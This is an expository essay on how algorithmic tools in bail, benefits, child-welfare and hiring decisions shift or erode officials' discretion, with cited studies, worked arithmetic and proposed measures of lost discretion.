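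Despite these delays, computers make decisions more consistent. A program that calculates student grants isn't influenced by whether an applicant arrived by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, which found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred when a system covered only part of the decision and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggested that the halfway stage, the screen-level bureaucracy, might be the worst of the three.

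Consistency also changes who bears the errors. Suppose an office decides 100,000 claims afresh each month. If caseworkers get 5% wrong at random, they make 5,000 errors a month, but a claimant who gets the wrong award in March will probably get the right one in April. A program that gets only 1% wrong makes 1,000 errors a month, but if the cause is a faulty rule about students, the same 1,000 students get the wrong award every month until someone fixes the rule. Over ten months, each of those students gets ten wrong awards, while claimants assessed by caseworkers get an average of 0.5 each.

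Even so, caseworkers aren't necessarily better. Their errors may not be random, as the women with smaller grants found, and retraining hundreds of people is harder than changing one rule. Citron even suggests that distortions in code are more likely to help some people and hurt others, whereas a prejudiced official repeatedly harms the same group. The program's advantage depends heavily on how quickly its owners find a bad rule and whether they are willing to change it. An office may lose much of that advantage if it saves money by dismissing everyone who would have noticed the error.

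### Does discretion move or vanish?

Bratus and Shubina (2015), in *Computerization, Discretion, Freedom*, claim that automation can shift discretion to neighbouring tasks but can't simply eliminate it. They reason that every complex activity produces situations its program can't handle, and that the work breaks down if nobody nearby can depart from the program.

They illustrate this with a hospital emergency department where nurses obtained drugs from a computerised dispenser. When a critically ill patient arrived, a nurse found the dispenser frozen, with the message "Printer not available". A failed software upgrade two weeks earlier had eventually led to a flood of network messages that overwhelmed the dispenser. The hospital had a sealed emergency cart with drugs for treating a cardiac arrest, but the patient needed drugs to prevent one. Staff found some on top of another dispenser, a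 runner brought more from the pharmacy, and the patient improved. Afterwards the nurses began hoarding drugs, which undermined the inventory control that the dispenser was meant to provide.

Benefits staff have found similar ways around their software. Caseworkers in Colorado entered fictitious data to make the system produce correct awards, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), based on two years of observation at one agency, also describes caseworkers who had to do extra "repair work" around algorithms. Working around a system takes effort and may be risky. Discretion requires both the ability to bring about a better outcome and permission to do so, and a nurse with a secret supply of drugs has only the ability. Colorado's published workarounds came closer to discretion because officials had approved them.

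Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, expect discretion in algorithmic systems to gather wherever the rules leave something uncertain. They draw on the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French state-owned industrial monopoly, which had strict rules for almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they gained a good deal of power over how and when the work got done. Zouridis and colleagues report a related Dutch study by Frans Jorna and Pieter Wagenaar, which found that officials in system-level bureaucracies still had room to interpret the rules, and that their discretion had become hidden instead of moving elsewhere.

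These findings show that discretion often survives automation, but not that it always does. Bratus and Shubina's argument works best when a failure is obvious and staff have to deal with it, as when a nurse has a patient who needs a drug. It works less well when a benefits program wrongly refuses a claim, because the office can carry on as usual while the claimant goes without. The Dutch speeding fines are an even clearer counterexample, because no designer, clerk or prosecutor gained the power to reduce a fine when a sign was missing. The legislature could change the rule for all drivers, but nobody could any longer make an exception for one driver.

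McCann's claim that an algorithm is not a site of discretion holds up better. The Robodebt calculation always produced the same debt from the same income figures, leaving no room for choice. In Arkansas, assessors lost a choice they had previously had, and the officials responsible for the program didn't understand the choice they themselves had made. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* likewise warns that replacing civil servants with AI can obscure who is responsible.

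McCann sees the danger in the relationships between the people involved, because an algorithm can restrict discretion that the legislature expected officials to use. For example, a statute may let the housing office pay more in cases of hardship. If the program cannot consider hardship, caseworkers can no longer make those extra payments in practice, even though the legislature still permits them and the programmer has no right to make that choice.

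## How far does a computer's advice decide the outcome?

If the housing program only advises, a caseworker can still, officially, pay extra to a family in hardship. How many families get the money depends on how often caseworkers depart from the program's figure, and whether the right families get it depends on how well caseworkers choose when to depart. A study of advice needs to look at both, because how often officials override a computer doesn't show how well they do it.

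### From a forecast to a default

A single statistical model can advise a judge in at least four ways. Suppose that 30% of people with a record like the defendant's commit a new offence if released before trial.

| Form of advice | What the judge sees | What a designer has already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "30% of similar people offended again" | Which outcome to predict, and from which data |
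| Score | "Risk: 4 out of 6" | Also where each band of risk starts and ends |
| Recommended action | "Release, with weekly phone calls" | Also how much risk justifies detention |
| Default | A release order that takes effect unless the judge changes it | Also what happens if the judge does nothing |

The judge may legally choose any outcome in all four cases. A judge given only a forecast must still decide how much risk is too much, whereas a recommended action already includes that decision. A default also makes disagreeing take more effort than agreeing. It resembles level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the payment goes ahead unless the caseworker objects.

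Dozens of American jurisdictions give judges a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. As Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triage Score*, the tool uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It scores the risks of a missed court date and of a new offence from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. Each jurisdiction turns the scores into a recommended action using a framework that reflects its own values and circumstances, so two counties could give opposite advice about people with identical scores.

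A risk score also leaves out how much difference the judge's decision would make. Suppose Ana and Carl each have a 40% chance of offending if the judge releases them without bail. Bail would cut Ana's chance to 10% but leave Carl's unchanged, yet both get the same score. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that compare what would happen under each decision, but they have not built one for any court.

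### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias, or trusting a computer too readily, leads to both omission and commission errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes an omission error as missing a problem because the computer did not flag it, and a commission error as acting on wrong advice despite evidence against it. A caseworker makes an omission error by overlooking a contradictory payslip because no warning appeared, and a commission error by stopping an award because of a fraud warning when a letter in the file explains the odd payment.

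The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to ignore a tool's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the tool is more accurate than the person's own judgement. In some experiments, people knowingly gave up accuracy for some control over the tool's output.

According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, research on automation bias has concentrated on diagnosis, such as finding what is wrong with a patient or an aircraft, where someone could in principle establish the right answer. Research on algorithm aversion has concentrated on predictions, such as sales or students' grades, where any adviser will sometimes be wrong. Complex tasks and time pressure make people rely on a computer too much, while seeing it repeat the same mistake makes them rely on it less. An overworked caseworker might therefore follow the program on most claims but ignore it on the one type where it once caused an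 embarrassing error.

### How much advice changes decisions

People who agree with a computer's advice might have made the same decision without it, so a high rate of agreement does not prove automation bias. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The court commissioners who hold the first hearing after an arrest received advice from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in a random half of cases. The researchers also knew what the tool recommended in the other half, so they could measure how often the commissioners' decisions matched advice they had not seen.

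*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Commissioners could set cash bail or release the arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

| Outcome | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and commissioner both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Tool and commissioner both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
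| Only the tool chose cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the commissioner chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Commissioners who saw the advice made decisions that matched it in 75.5% of cases, but little of this appears to be deference, because the decisions of those who did not see it matched in 69.9%. The advice therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), or about one case in eighteen.

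Advice can also change decisions in opposite directions for different groups while the average barely changes. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, found little overall effect on decisions, but it found suggestive evidence that the advice made them more lenient for women and stricter for men whom the tool rated as risky.

In Utah, Imai and colleagues ran a similar trial with 9,855 first arrests, in which judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The Utah judges were much harsher than the tool, whereas the Wisconsin commissioners had been more lenient. When the tool recommended release without bail, Utah judges imposed cash bail about 80% of the time if they had not seen the recommendation and about 72% of the time if they had. The advice had a noticeable effect, but the judges who saw it rejected most recommendations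 to release people.

### The cost of disagreeing

People may follow advice they doubt because they expect more blame for a mistake of their own than for one they share with a computer. Suppose a caseworker must choose between the program's answer and one alternative, exactly one of which is right. If a mistake would bring the same blame either way, the caseworker should choose the alternative whenever the program is more likely to be wrong than right.

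Suppose managers blame a caseworker five times as heavily for a mistake made against the program's advice as for one made by following it. If p is the chance that the program is wrong, the expected blame is p for following the advice and 5(1 − p) for overriding it. Overriding it is safer for the caseworker only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. If the caseworker must also justify an override in writing, and finds that as unpleasant as half a unit of blame, the threshold rises to about 92%. A caseworker who is 90% sure that the program is wrong would then follow it anyway, despite still having the authority to decide.

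Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence of something similar among bail judges in Kentucky, who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that this happened even where the predicted risk stayed the same, so the judges were not simply responding to new information about defendants. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability for a mistake.

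Elections can also push judges to follow a computer's advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The rate of misconduct by released defendants barely changed, which suggests that following the advice more often protected the judges more than the public.

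An office may still have good reasons to ask for explanations. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which making people accountable to others reduced automation bias. The problem is requiring reasons only from those who disagree. If the housing office asked for reasons on a random sample of all decisions, including those that matched the program's figure, caseworkers would have to think about the advice, and rejecting it would not mean extra work.

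### When a departure helps

Suppose a program chooses between two possible answers for each of 100 claims and gets 80 right, and caseworkers override it in 20. If they pick those 20 at random, they will typically correct 4 wrong answers and spoil 16 right ones, so the number of correct decisions falls from 80 to 68. If they have information that the program lacks, they might correct 12 and spoil 8, which raises the total to 84. Overrides help only if the program was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

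*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined how well recruiters at 15 firms chose their exceptions to an online test's ratings. The test rated applicants for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work, as green (best), yellow or red (worst), but recruiters could hire anyone. The researchers counted one exception for each pair of applicants in which the recruiter hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one, then divided the total by the maximum possible for that group of applicants. For example, if a recruiter hires one green and one yellow from a group of three greens and two yellows, two greens remain unhired, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is 2/6, or 33%.

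The average exception rate was 22%. People stayed in their jobs about 25% longer after the firms introduced the test, but across 445 recruiters, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. Hoffman and colleagues also compared red applicants with the green and yellow applicants whom a recruiter had passed over for them but hired in a later month. The greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and the yellows about 12% longer.

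The firms did not randomly give some recruiters more freedom than others. The data also did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where a green applicant turned the job down. This is less likely in groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, and the results there were similar. Recruiters might also have been looking for productive workers instead of loyal ones, but there was no sign that exceptions raised productivity in the available output figures, which covered about a quarter of hires. The evidence against these recruiters' overrides is fairly strong, but it comes from simple jobs in which the recruiter usually did not supervise the person hired.

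### Judges against the algorithm

Judges may override a bail algorithm because they disagree about who is dangerous, or because they would accept more or less risk than the algorithm's designers. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separates these reasons by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, it estimates how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

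Part of that estimate concerns people whom the judge detained, who therefore had no chance to misbehave. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could compare lenient and strict judges to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved if released.

The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. The advice still influenced them, as shown by a drop of nearly 14 percentage points in release rates at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain.

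On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges chose their overrides no better than at random.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the less successful ones, and they overrode it for defendants who looked similar in the data it used. The two groups differed mainly in how they used other information. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on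 release.

Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, which makes it hard to let only those judges override the algorithm. Their conclusion also depends on the law in that city, which required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Where judges may also consider a defendant's children or job, an override that raises the misconduct rate might still be a good decision.

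### When better advice would change little

The Wisconsin trial's results were less favourable to algorithms. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake: setting cash bail for someone who would not have offended or missed court without it, and giving a signature bond to someone who then did either. Nobody can observe the first kind directly, but random assignment lets researchers compare the two groups.

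Suppose 70 out of 100 people in each group would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If commissioners give signature bonds to 55 of those 70 in one group and 52 in the other, they have set unnecessary bail for 15 people in the first group and 18 in the second. The researchers do not know how many people would really stay out of trouble, but they know the number should be about the same in both groups, so the difference of three is reliable even though the counts of 15 and 18 are not.

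By this method, showing commissioners the advice did not significantly improve their accuracy. The tool alone would have done worse than the commissioners, mainly because it would have set unnecessary bail more often. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that the best rule for when to show the advice, showing it only for people with many risk factors, would reduce mistakes about new offences by only one percentage point.

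These results conflict with the study of 62 judges less than they seem to. In cases where commissioners did not see the Wisconsin tool's advice, the tool recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time and the commissioners set it 25.2% of the time. A comparison at the same release rate, like the one in the mid-Atlantic city, would have removed this difference in strictness. The Wisconsin result therefore depends partly on where the county set the tool's thresholds, which it could have changed without altering the scores.

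*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported the trial's final results. The advice changed some decisions. Among people with a score of 5 for new offences, the share given signature bonds fell from 58% to 45% when commissioners saw the tool's output. Yet 28% of people in the group with advice were accused of a new offence, compared with 27% in the group without, and the advice had no significant effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

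The researchers' best guess is that the scores did not distinguish risk well in Dane County and that bail rarely changed behaviour. They estimated that the commissioner's decision would affect the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. If so, even perfect advice and perfectly chosen overrides could have prevented few offences, although bail is still a serious matter for anyone who has to find the money.

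In Utah, the value of the advice depended on how Imai and colleagues weighed the possible mistakes. The advice made judges more lenient, so it looked better when the researchers counted cash bail as a serious harm. With other weights, the ranking could change or become unclear. Whether an override improves an outcome therefore depends partly on values, and more data cannot settle that part.

### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

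A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see whether people notice bad advice. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home or be the subject of another call. If the score for removal is 18 or more, staff must investigate unless a supervisor approves not doing so.

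For some time, the system wrongly treated certain facts as absent, for instance by recording a count as zero, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with staff's decisions. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

Staff could do this because they heard what the caller said and could look up the family's records themselves. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* emphasises that this access let them consider the family's correct history when a score was miscalculated. If the county had shown them only the score, they would have had little chance of noticing the error.

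This study shows that people with independent information can resist a computer's mistakes, even when their organisation makes it harder to disagree. It does not show directly that the overrides made children safer, because the errors were often small and the study compared staff decisions with the corrected score.

Staff and tools may also correct each other's biases. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* cites research which found that the Allegheny tool's decisions alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding it. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (2025) compared workers with and without a tool, and found that access to it reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Both could be true, since workers and a tool together could be fairer than either alone. However, De-Arteaga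 and colleagues found no significant change in disparities after Allegheny introduced its tool.

An agency's procedures can affect overrides as much as the quality of its tools. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* draws on eight months of research at a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest, where researchers attended 55 meetings, interviewed 20 people and examined four algorithms in daily use. They concluded that relying too heavily on algorithms to serve bureaucratic processes could damage caseworkers' discretion, but that they could help caseworkers use their judgement if the agency's procedures fully supported this. The study did not measure how often overrides were right, but it helps explain why the same score might guide staff at one agency and constrain them at another.

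### What people learn by asking

A college adviser can ask a student how things are going and learn things that no administrative database contains. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied this through a trial at Georgia State University that began with the students who entered in 2016. The trial assigned 520 students to intensive advising, which included software that estimated how much support each student needed, and 517 to ordinary advising. After four years, the intensive group's grades were 0.16 points higher on average, and its students had earned about six more credits.

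Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with the intensive group and recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave, such as correcting a timetable or suggesting career counselling. The researchers then compared students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm. If advisers had used only those data, their choice of whom to help should have been unrelated to anything else that affected students' later results. For five kinds of help, their choice was related to those results. The researchers estimated that two out of three interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted", meaning that advisers used information an algorithm lacked to choose students who would benefit.

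Advisers may have directed career counselling to students they correctly saw as likely to benefit, or the counselling may have helped everyone equally and produced the same statistical pattern. Schechtman and colleagues proved that observational data alone cannot establish that experts target help in this way. The advisers' notes support the targeting explanation, since they often mention money problems, personal circumstances and career plans. But the trial randomised the whole advising programme rather than the advisers' freedom to use their judgement. Georgia State was also the only one of eleven institutions where the programme had significant benefits.

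Still, these studies follow a rough pattern in which people did best when they could talk to someone or check the records, and worst when they had little to go on beyond a short report or a job interview. Research on doctors is consistent with this. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which AI predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when they also had contextual information about the patient. They also cite evidence that most departures from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, were not justified by differences in how patients responded to treatment. Extra information helps only people who can tell which parts matter, and most of the 62 judges apparently could not.

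### Learning when to trust the advice

People can learn when to override a computer if they later find out whether they or the computer was right. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone. On decision tasks, AI did better alone than with people, according to Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don’t*. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that these experiments may have given people too little chance to learn. Seeing the correct answer after each case helps people judge their own accuracy and the AI's, and work out how to combine the two.

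Hurricane forecasters find out within days how accurate their forecasts were. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, but its human forecasters still decide the official forecast. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The center ranks the model among its best tools.

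*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compares an AI model's storm forecasts with the official ones for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well. Forecasters would therefore have predicted paths better by copying the model, although they could not have been sure of that when the season began.

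Storm forecasters can now score every model and every decision to depart from it, because a storm follows the same path whatever they forecast. Bail judges lack this advantage because they never learn whether someone they detained would have come to court.

### Advice that answers back

Most of this evidence, even in the newest papers, concerns simple scores. The Wisconsin analysis was published in 2025 but covers hearings from 2017 to 2019. Advice that a language model gives in conversation may affect people differently than a score does.

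Ben-Michael and colleagues tested one language model, Llama 3, by giving it the facts that the Public Safety Assessment uses and asking it to decide each Wisconsin case. It would have set much more unnecessary bail than the commissioners did. The test doesn't show how a commissioner would respond to a current model's advice, because Llama 3 decided alone and because it dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the models of late 2026.

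*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive in conversation than debate champions. The AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

These results may not carry over to officials, because a donor talking to a chatbot doesn't have a judge's case file or legal duty. But a chatbot can give a fluent answer to each of a caseworker's doubts, whether or not its advice is right, which a score of 4 out of 6 cannot do. Explanations are not a dependable safeguard either. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped people understand how the system worked but did not help them judge whether its output was correct.

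A caseworker could guard against this by writing down an award before opening the chat. The office could then compare that figure with the final one to see how much the conversation had changed it.

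## How can lost discretion be measured?

Comparing a caseworker's own figure with the final award shows how far advice moved one decision. It doesn't cover claims that never reached the caseworker, or amounts that the payment screen wouldn't accept. A fuller measurement of displaced discretion needs three numbers:

- Cases seen: the share of all cases that a person can look at before the outcome takes effect.
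- Options left: the set of outcomes that the person can bring about in each of those cases.
- Disagreements won: how often the person's own judgement prevails when it differs from the computer's.

Each measure needs a baseline from before the computer was introduced, because displaced discretion is the difference between discretion before and after. A caseworker whose supervisor used to change half of their awards had less discretion to lose than one who worked unsupervised.

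### Cases seen

One way to measure lost discretion is to divide the number of cases that reach staff by the total number of cases. Recruiters in the hiring example saw 875 of 10,000 applications, or 8.75%, and Dutch officials handled 23% of child benefit applications in 2014. The total has to come from the computer's logs, because staff have no record of cases that never reached them.

Seeing a case is harder to define. If recruiters may open rejected applications but never do, they can see 100% of cases but actually see only 8.75%, and an auditor should probably report both figures.

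Mandatory outcomes cause a similar problem. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) describes Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline as automatically sending reports above a certain risk score to investigation, while a social worker decides the rest. That description implies that nobody uses judgement on the high-scoring reports, but staff could leave one uninvestigated if a supervisor agreed. It is more accurate to count these reports as seen by staff and to record that staff had only one option without a supervisor's permission.

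### Options left

Economists describe the choice that one person leaves to another as a set of permitted actions. A principal, who has the right to decide, sets these limits and lets an agent pick an action within them. The agent knows more about the case but wants something slightly different, and the principal can't fix this with bonuses. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, call the permitted actions the delegation set. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, traces the approach to Bengt Holmström's 1978 dissertation and a 1984 paper.

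Suppose the right award for a family is equally likely to be any amount from 300 to 400. The office wants to pay exactly the right amount, but only the caseworker knows what it is, and the caseworker prefers to pay 20 more. A caseworker who can choose freely overpays by 20 every time. If the office fixes every award at 350, the average error rises to 25.

A cap of 380 does better than either. The 60% of families who should get up to 360 still receive 20 too much. The other 40% all receive 380, which is wrong by 10 on average. The average error is therefore 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16, and no other cap gives a lower one.

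When a family should get 400, both the office and the caseworker would like to pay more than 380. The 380 cap is still worthwhile because a caseworker who could pay 400 would also pay it to families who should get 380. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) describes the same trade-off in general terms. Alonso and Matouschek show that an unbroken range, such as 300 to 380, is the best set of payments to allow when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

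Xu applies the theory to yes-or-no decisions that start from an algorithm's prediction. Suppose a program estimates a 50% chance that a claim is fraudulent. The office wants to investigate any claim above 40%, but the caseworker, who finds investigations a burden, would investigate only above 60%. If a phone call to the claimant will move the estimate to either 30% or 70%, the office gains by letting the caseworker decide, because both would drop the claim at 30% and investigate at 70%. If the call will move it only to 45% or 55%, the caseworker will drop the claim either way, and the office does better by ordering an investigation itself. Xu concludes that keeping a person in every decision can make some decisions worse than they would be with no person involved.

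The number of options a person has can be a misleading measure of their discretion. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) examines veto delegation, in which one side can only accept the other's proposal or reject it for a fixed alternative. For example, a caseworker may only be able to approve or refuse an award of 350. If refusal means the family gets nothing, a caseworker who thinks 340 is right will almost certainly approve 350. A choice between 340 and 350 also has two options, but it would let this caseworker pay the amount they think is right. An auditor could therefore measure the gap between the outcome a person wanted and the nearest one available, much as the size of a safety filter's correction measures how much discretion a driver loses.

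A computer can also draw up the set. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this with 1,600 people who played 16,000 rounds of a game about fighting a wildfire. The map had 100 tiles, and at each step the player chose one burning tile to put out. An AI agent scored every burning tile, and the system rescaled the scores so that the best tile had 1 and the worst had 0. Players could choose only tiles that scored within a set distance, ε, of the best one. With scores of 1, 0.95, 0.6 and 0, an ε of 0.1 leaves two tiles and an ε of 1 leaves all four. (The system also gave every tile except the best a small random boost.)

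Players did best with ε at around 0.1. Judged by how many tiles caught fire, their average result was about 30% better than that of players who could choose freely and 2.3% better than the AI agent's. Losing options can therefore improve someone's decisions, at least in a simple game where nobody's rights are at stake.

The value of ε is a poor measure of discretion, though, because the number of options it leaves varies and has to be counted in each case. If the AI agent rates several tiles almost equally, the player can choose among them, but if one tile is clearly best, the same ε may leave only that one.

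Whether a short list is binding also matters. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) compared a strict system, where people had to choose an image's label from a short list, with a lenient one that added the option "Other". People performed better with the strict system. Level 3 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale could describe both systems, even though only the strict one takes options away.

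### Disagreements won

A caseworker can be free to choose any option and still have little influence over awards. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss has the right to choose a project and a subordinate may propose one. The boss investigates the projects and, with probability E, learns which is best. Otherwise the boss learns nothing and does best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, because a blind choice would probably be worse. If the subordinate has a proposal with probability e, the subordinate has real authority in (1 − E)e of cases, despite having no formal authority.

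In the housing example, the caseworker takes the boss's place and the program takes the subordinate's. The program always produces a figure, so e is 1. If the caseworker has time to look properly into 20% of claims, the program's figure settles the other 80%. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency both make a boss more likely to approve without checking. A manager who doubles the caseload could therefore reduce caseworkers' real authority without changing their formal powers. The comparison isn't perfect, because a program has no interests of its own. Any control the caseworker loses goes to the people who set the program's rule, provided they understood what they were choosing.

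Aghion and Tirole suggest several ways to measure real authority, including questionnaires and counting how often a boss overrules subordinates. But they warn that such a count must be corrected for self-censorship. Subordinates won't propose a project they know the boss will reject, so a boss with firm control may rarely overrule anyone. Counting how often caseworkers override a computer has a similar weakness, except that the person who holds back is the one with the power to override.

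Suppose a north office and a south office each handle 1,000 claims, and caseworkers in each depart from the program's recommendation in 40. In the north office, caseworkers privately disagreed with the program in 200 cases, so they followed their own judgment in 20% of disagreements. In the south office, they disagreed in only 40 cases, so they followed their own judgment in all of them.

The override rate is 4% in both offices because it is the product of two other rates:

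override rate = rate of disagreement × share of disagreements won

Caseworkers in the north office disagreed with 20% of the computer's proposed awards and changed 20% of those, while caseworkers in the south office disagreed with 4% and changed all of them. Payment records show only that each office changed 4% of awards. A manager who relied on them would not know that caseworkers in the north office had approved 160 awards they thought were wrong.

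### Finding the missing number

An office can measure how often caseworkers disagree with a program by asking for their own figure before showing them the program's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues used this method in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eight gave provisional answers before seeing an AI system's, and the other 11 saw the AI's answers from the start. The eight revised only about 5% of the answers on which they had differed from the AI.

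That figure probably doesn't apply to the other 11, because giving a provisional answer seems to have changed how people used the AI. The system flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. At that threshold, a flag made radiologists 24 percentage points more likely to report the finding if they saw the AI's answers from the start, but only 11 points more likely if they had answered first. People may be reluctant to reverse an answer they have already given, so asking for a provisional answer can protect the discretion that the office is trying to measure.

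Answering first didn't make the radiologists more accurate. They agreed with the majority view of other radiologists on 90% of findings, compared with 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. Caseworkers might also write down the figure they expect the program to give, especially if their manager will see the comparison.

The other method is to hide the advice in a random half of cases, as the Wisconsin bail trial did. In the north office, 20% of awards would differ from the program's figure when caseworkers couldn't see it, and 4% when they could. Caseworkers there would therefore have kept their own figure in 4 of every 20 disagreements, or 20%. In the south office, both rates would be 4%, so caseworkers would have kept their own figure in 100% of disagreements.

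The Wisconsin figures from Ben-Michael and colleagues allow the same calculation with real data. Commissioners' decisions differed from the tool's recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they had not seen it, and in 24.5% when they had. This suggests that commissioners followed their own views in about 81% of disagreements, although given the sampling error the true figure could be roughly two-thirds to 95%. A high figure is consistent with a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, which concluded that AI tools have so far changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all.

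This calculation assumes that advice never pushes people away from what it recommends. If some commissioners reacted against the tool, the true share is below 81%. The method also gives only an average, whereas recording people's judgements before they see the advice shows who gave way and in which cases.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* also explicitly assumes that showing advice in one case doesn't affect decisions in others. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt this. They define a judge's responsiveness as the chance of following the computer when the judge would otherwise have decided differently, which is 100% minus the share of disagreements the judge wins. They suggest responsiveness may rise as judges see advice more often, and fall as they see more high-risk warnings or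 more mistakes.

Suppose responsiveness is 10% plus one-fifth of the share of cases with advice. In an experiment where judges see advice in half of cases, responsiveness is 20% and the judge's view prevails in 80% of disagreements. If the court later shows advice in every case, responsiveness rises to 30% and the judge's view prevails in 70%.

The Wisconsin researchers tested whether one case affected another and found no statistically significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test kept the overall share of cases with advice the same, so it could not detect an effect of that share. They recommend studying trials in which some judges always see the advice and others never do. When they simulated different designs using the Wisconsin data, the estimated effect of the advice changed by a factor of up to ten for non-white women but very little for white men. The simulations rely on the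 assumption that judges behave as the model describes, so they don't establish that the original estimate was wrong.

To measure lost discretion in past decisions, an office needs at least a record of what the software advised. At Georgia State University, Schechtman and colleagues had detailed logs of what advisers did but not the software's past predictions, so they could not count how often advisers had departed from those predictions.

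### The four roles compared

The table gives typical answers for each role, although individual systems vary.

| Role | Cases seen | Options left | Who can correct an error | How soon | Who gained the discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Those the filter passes | All, in those cases | Anyone able to check the rejected cases | When someone checks, which may be never | Whoever chose the score and threshold |
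| Automatic control | Few of the individual corrections | The target, and commands within any limits | The controller for disturbances, a person for a faulty sensor | Often within seconds, but a sensor fault can last until someone finds it | Whoever designed the controller and its limits |
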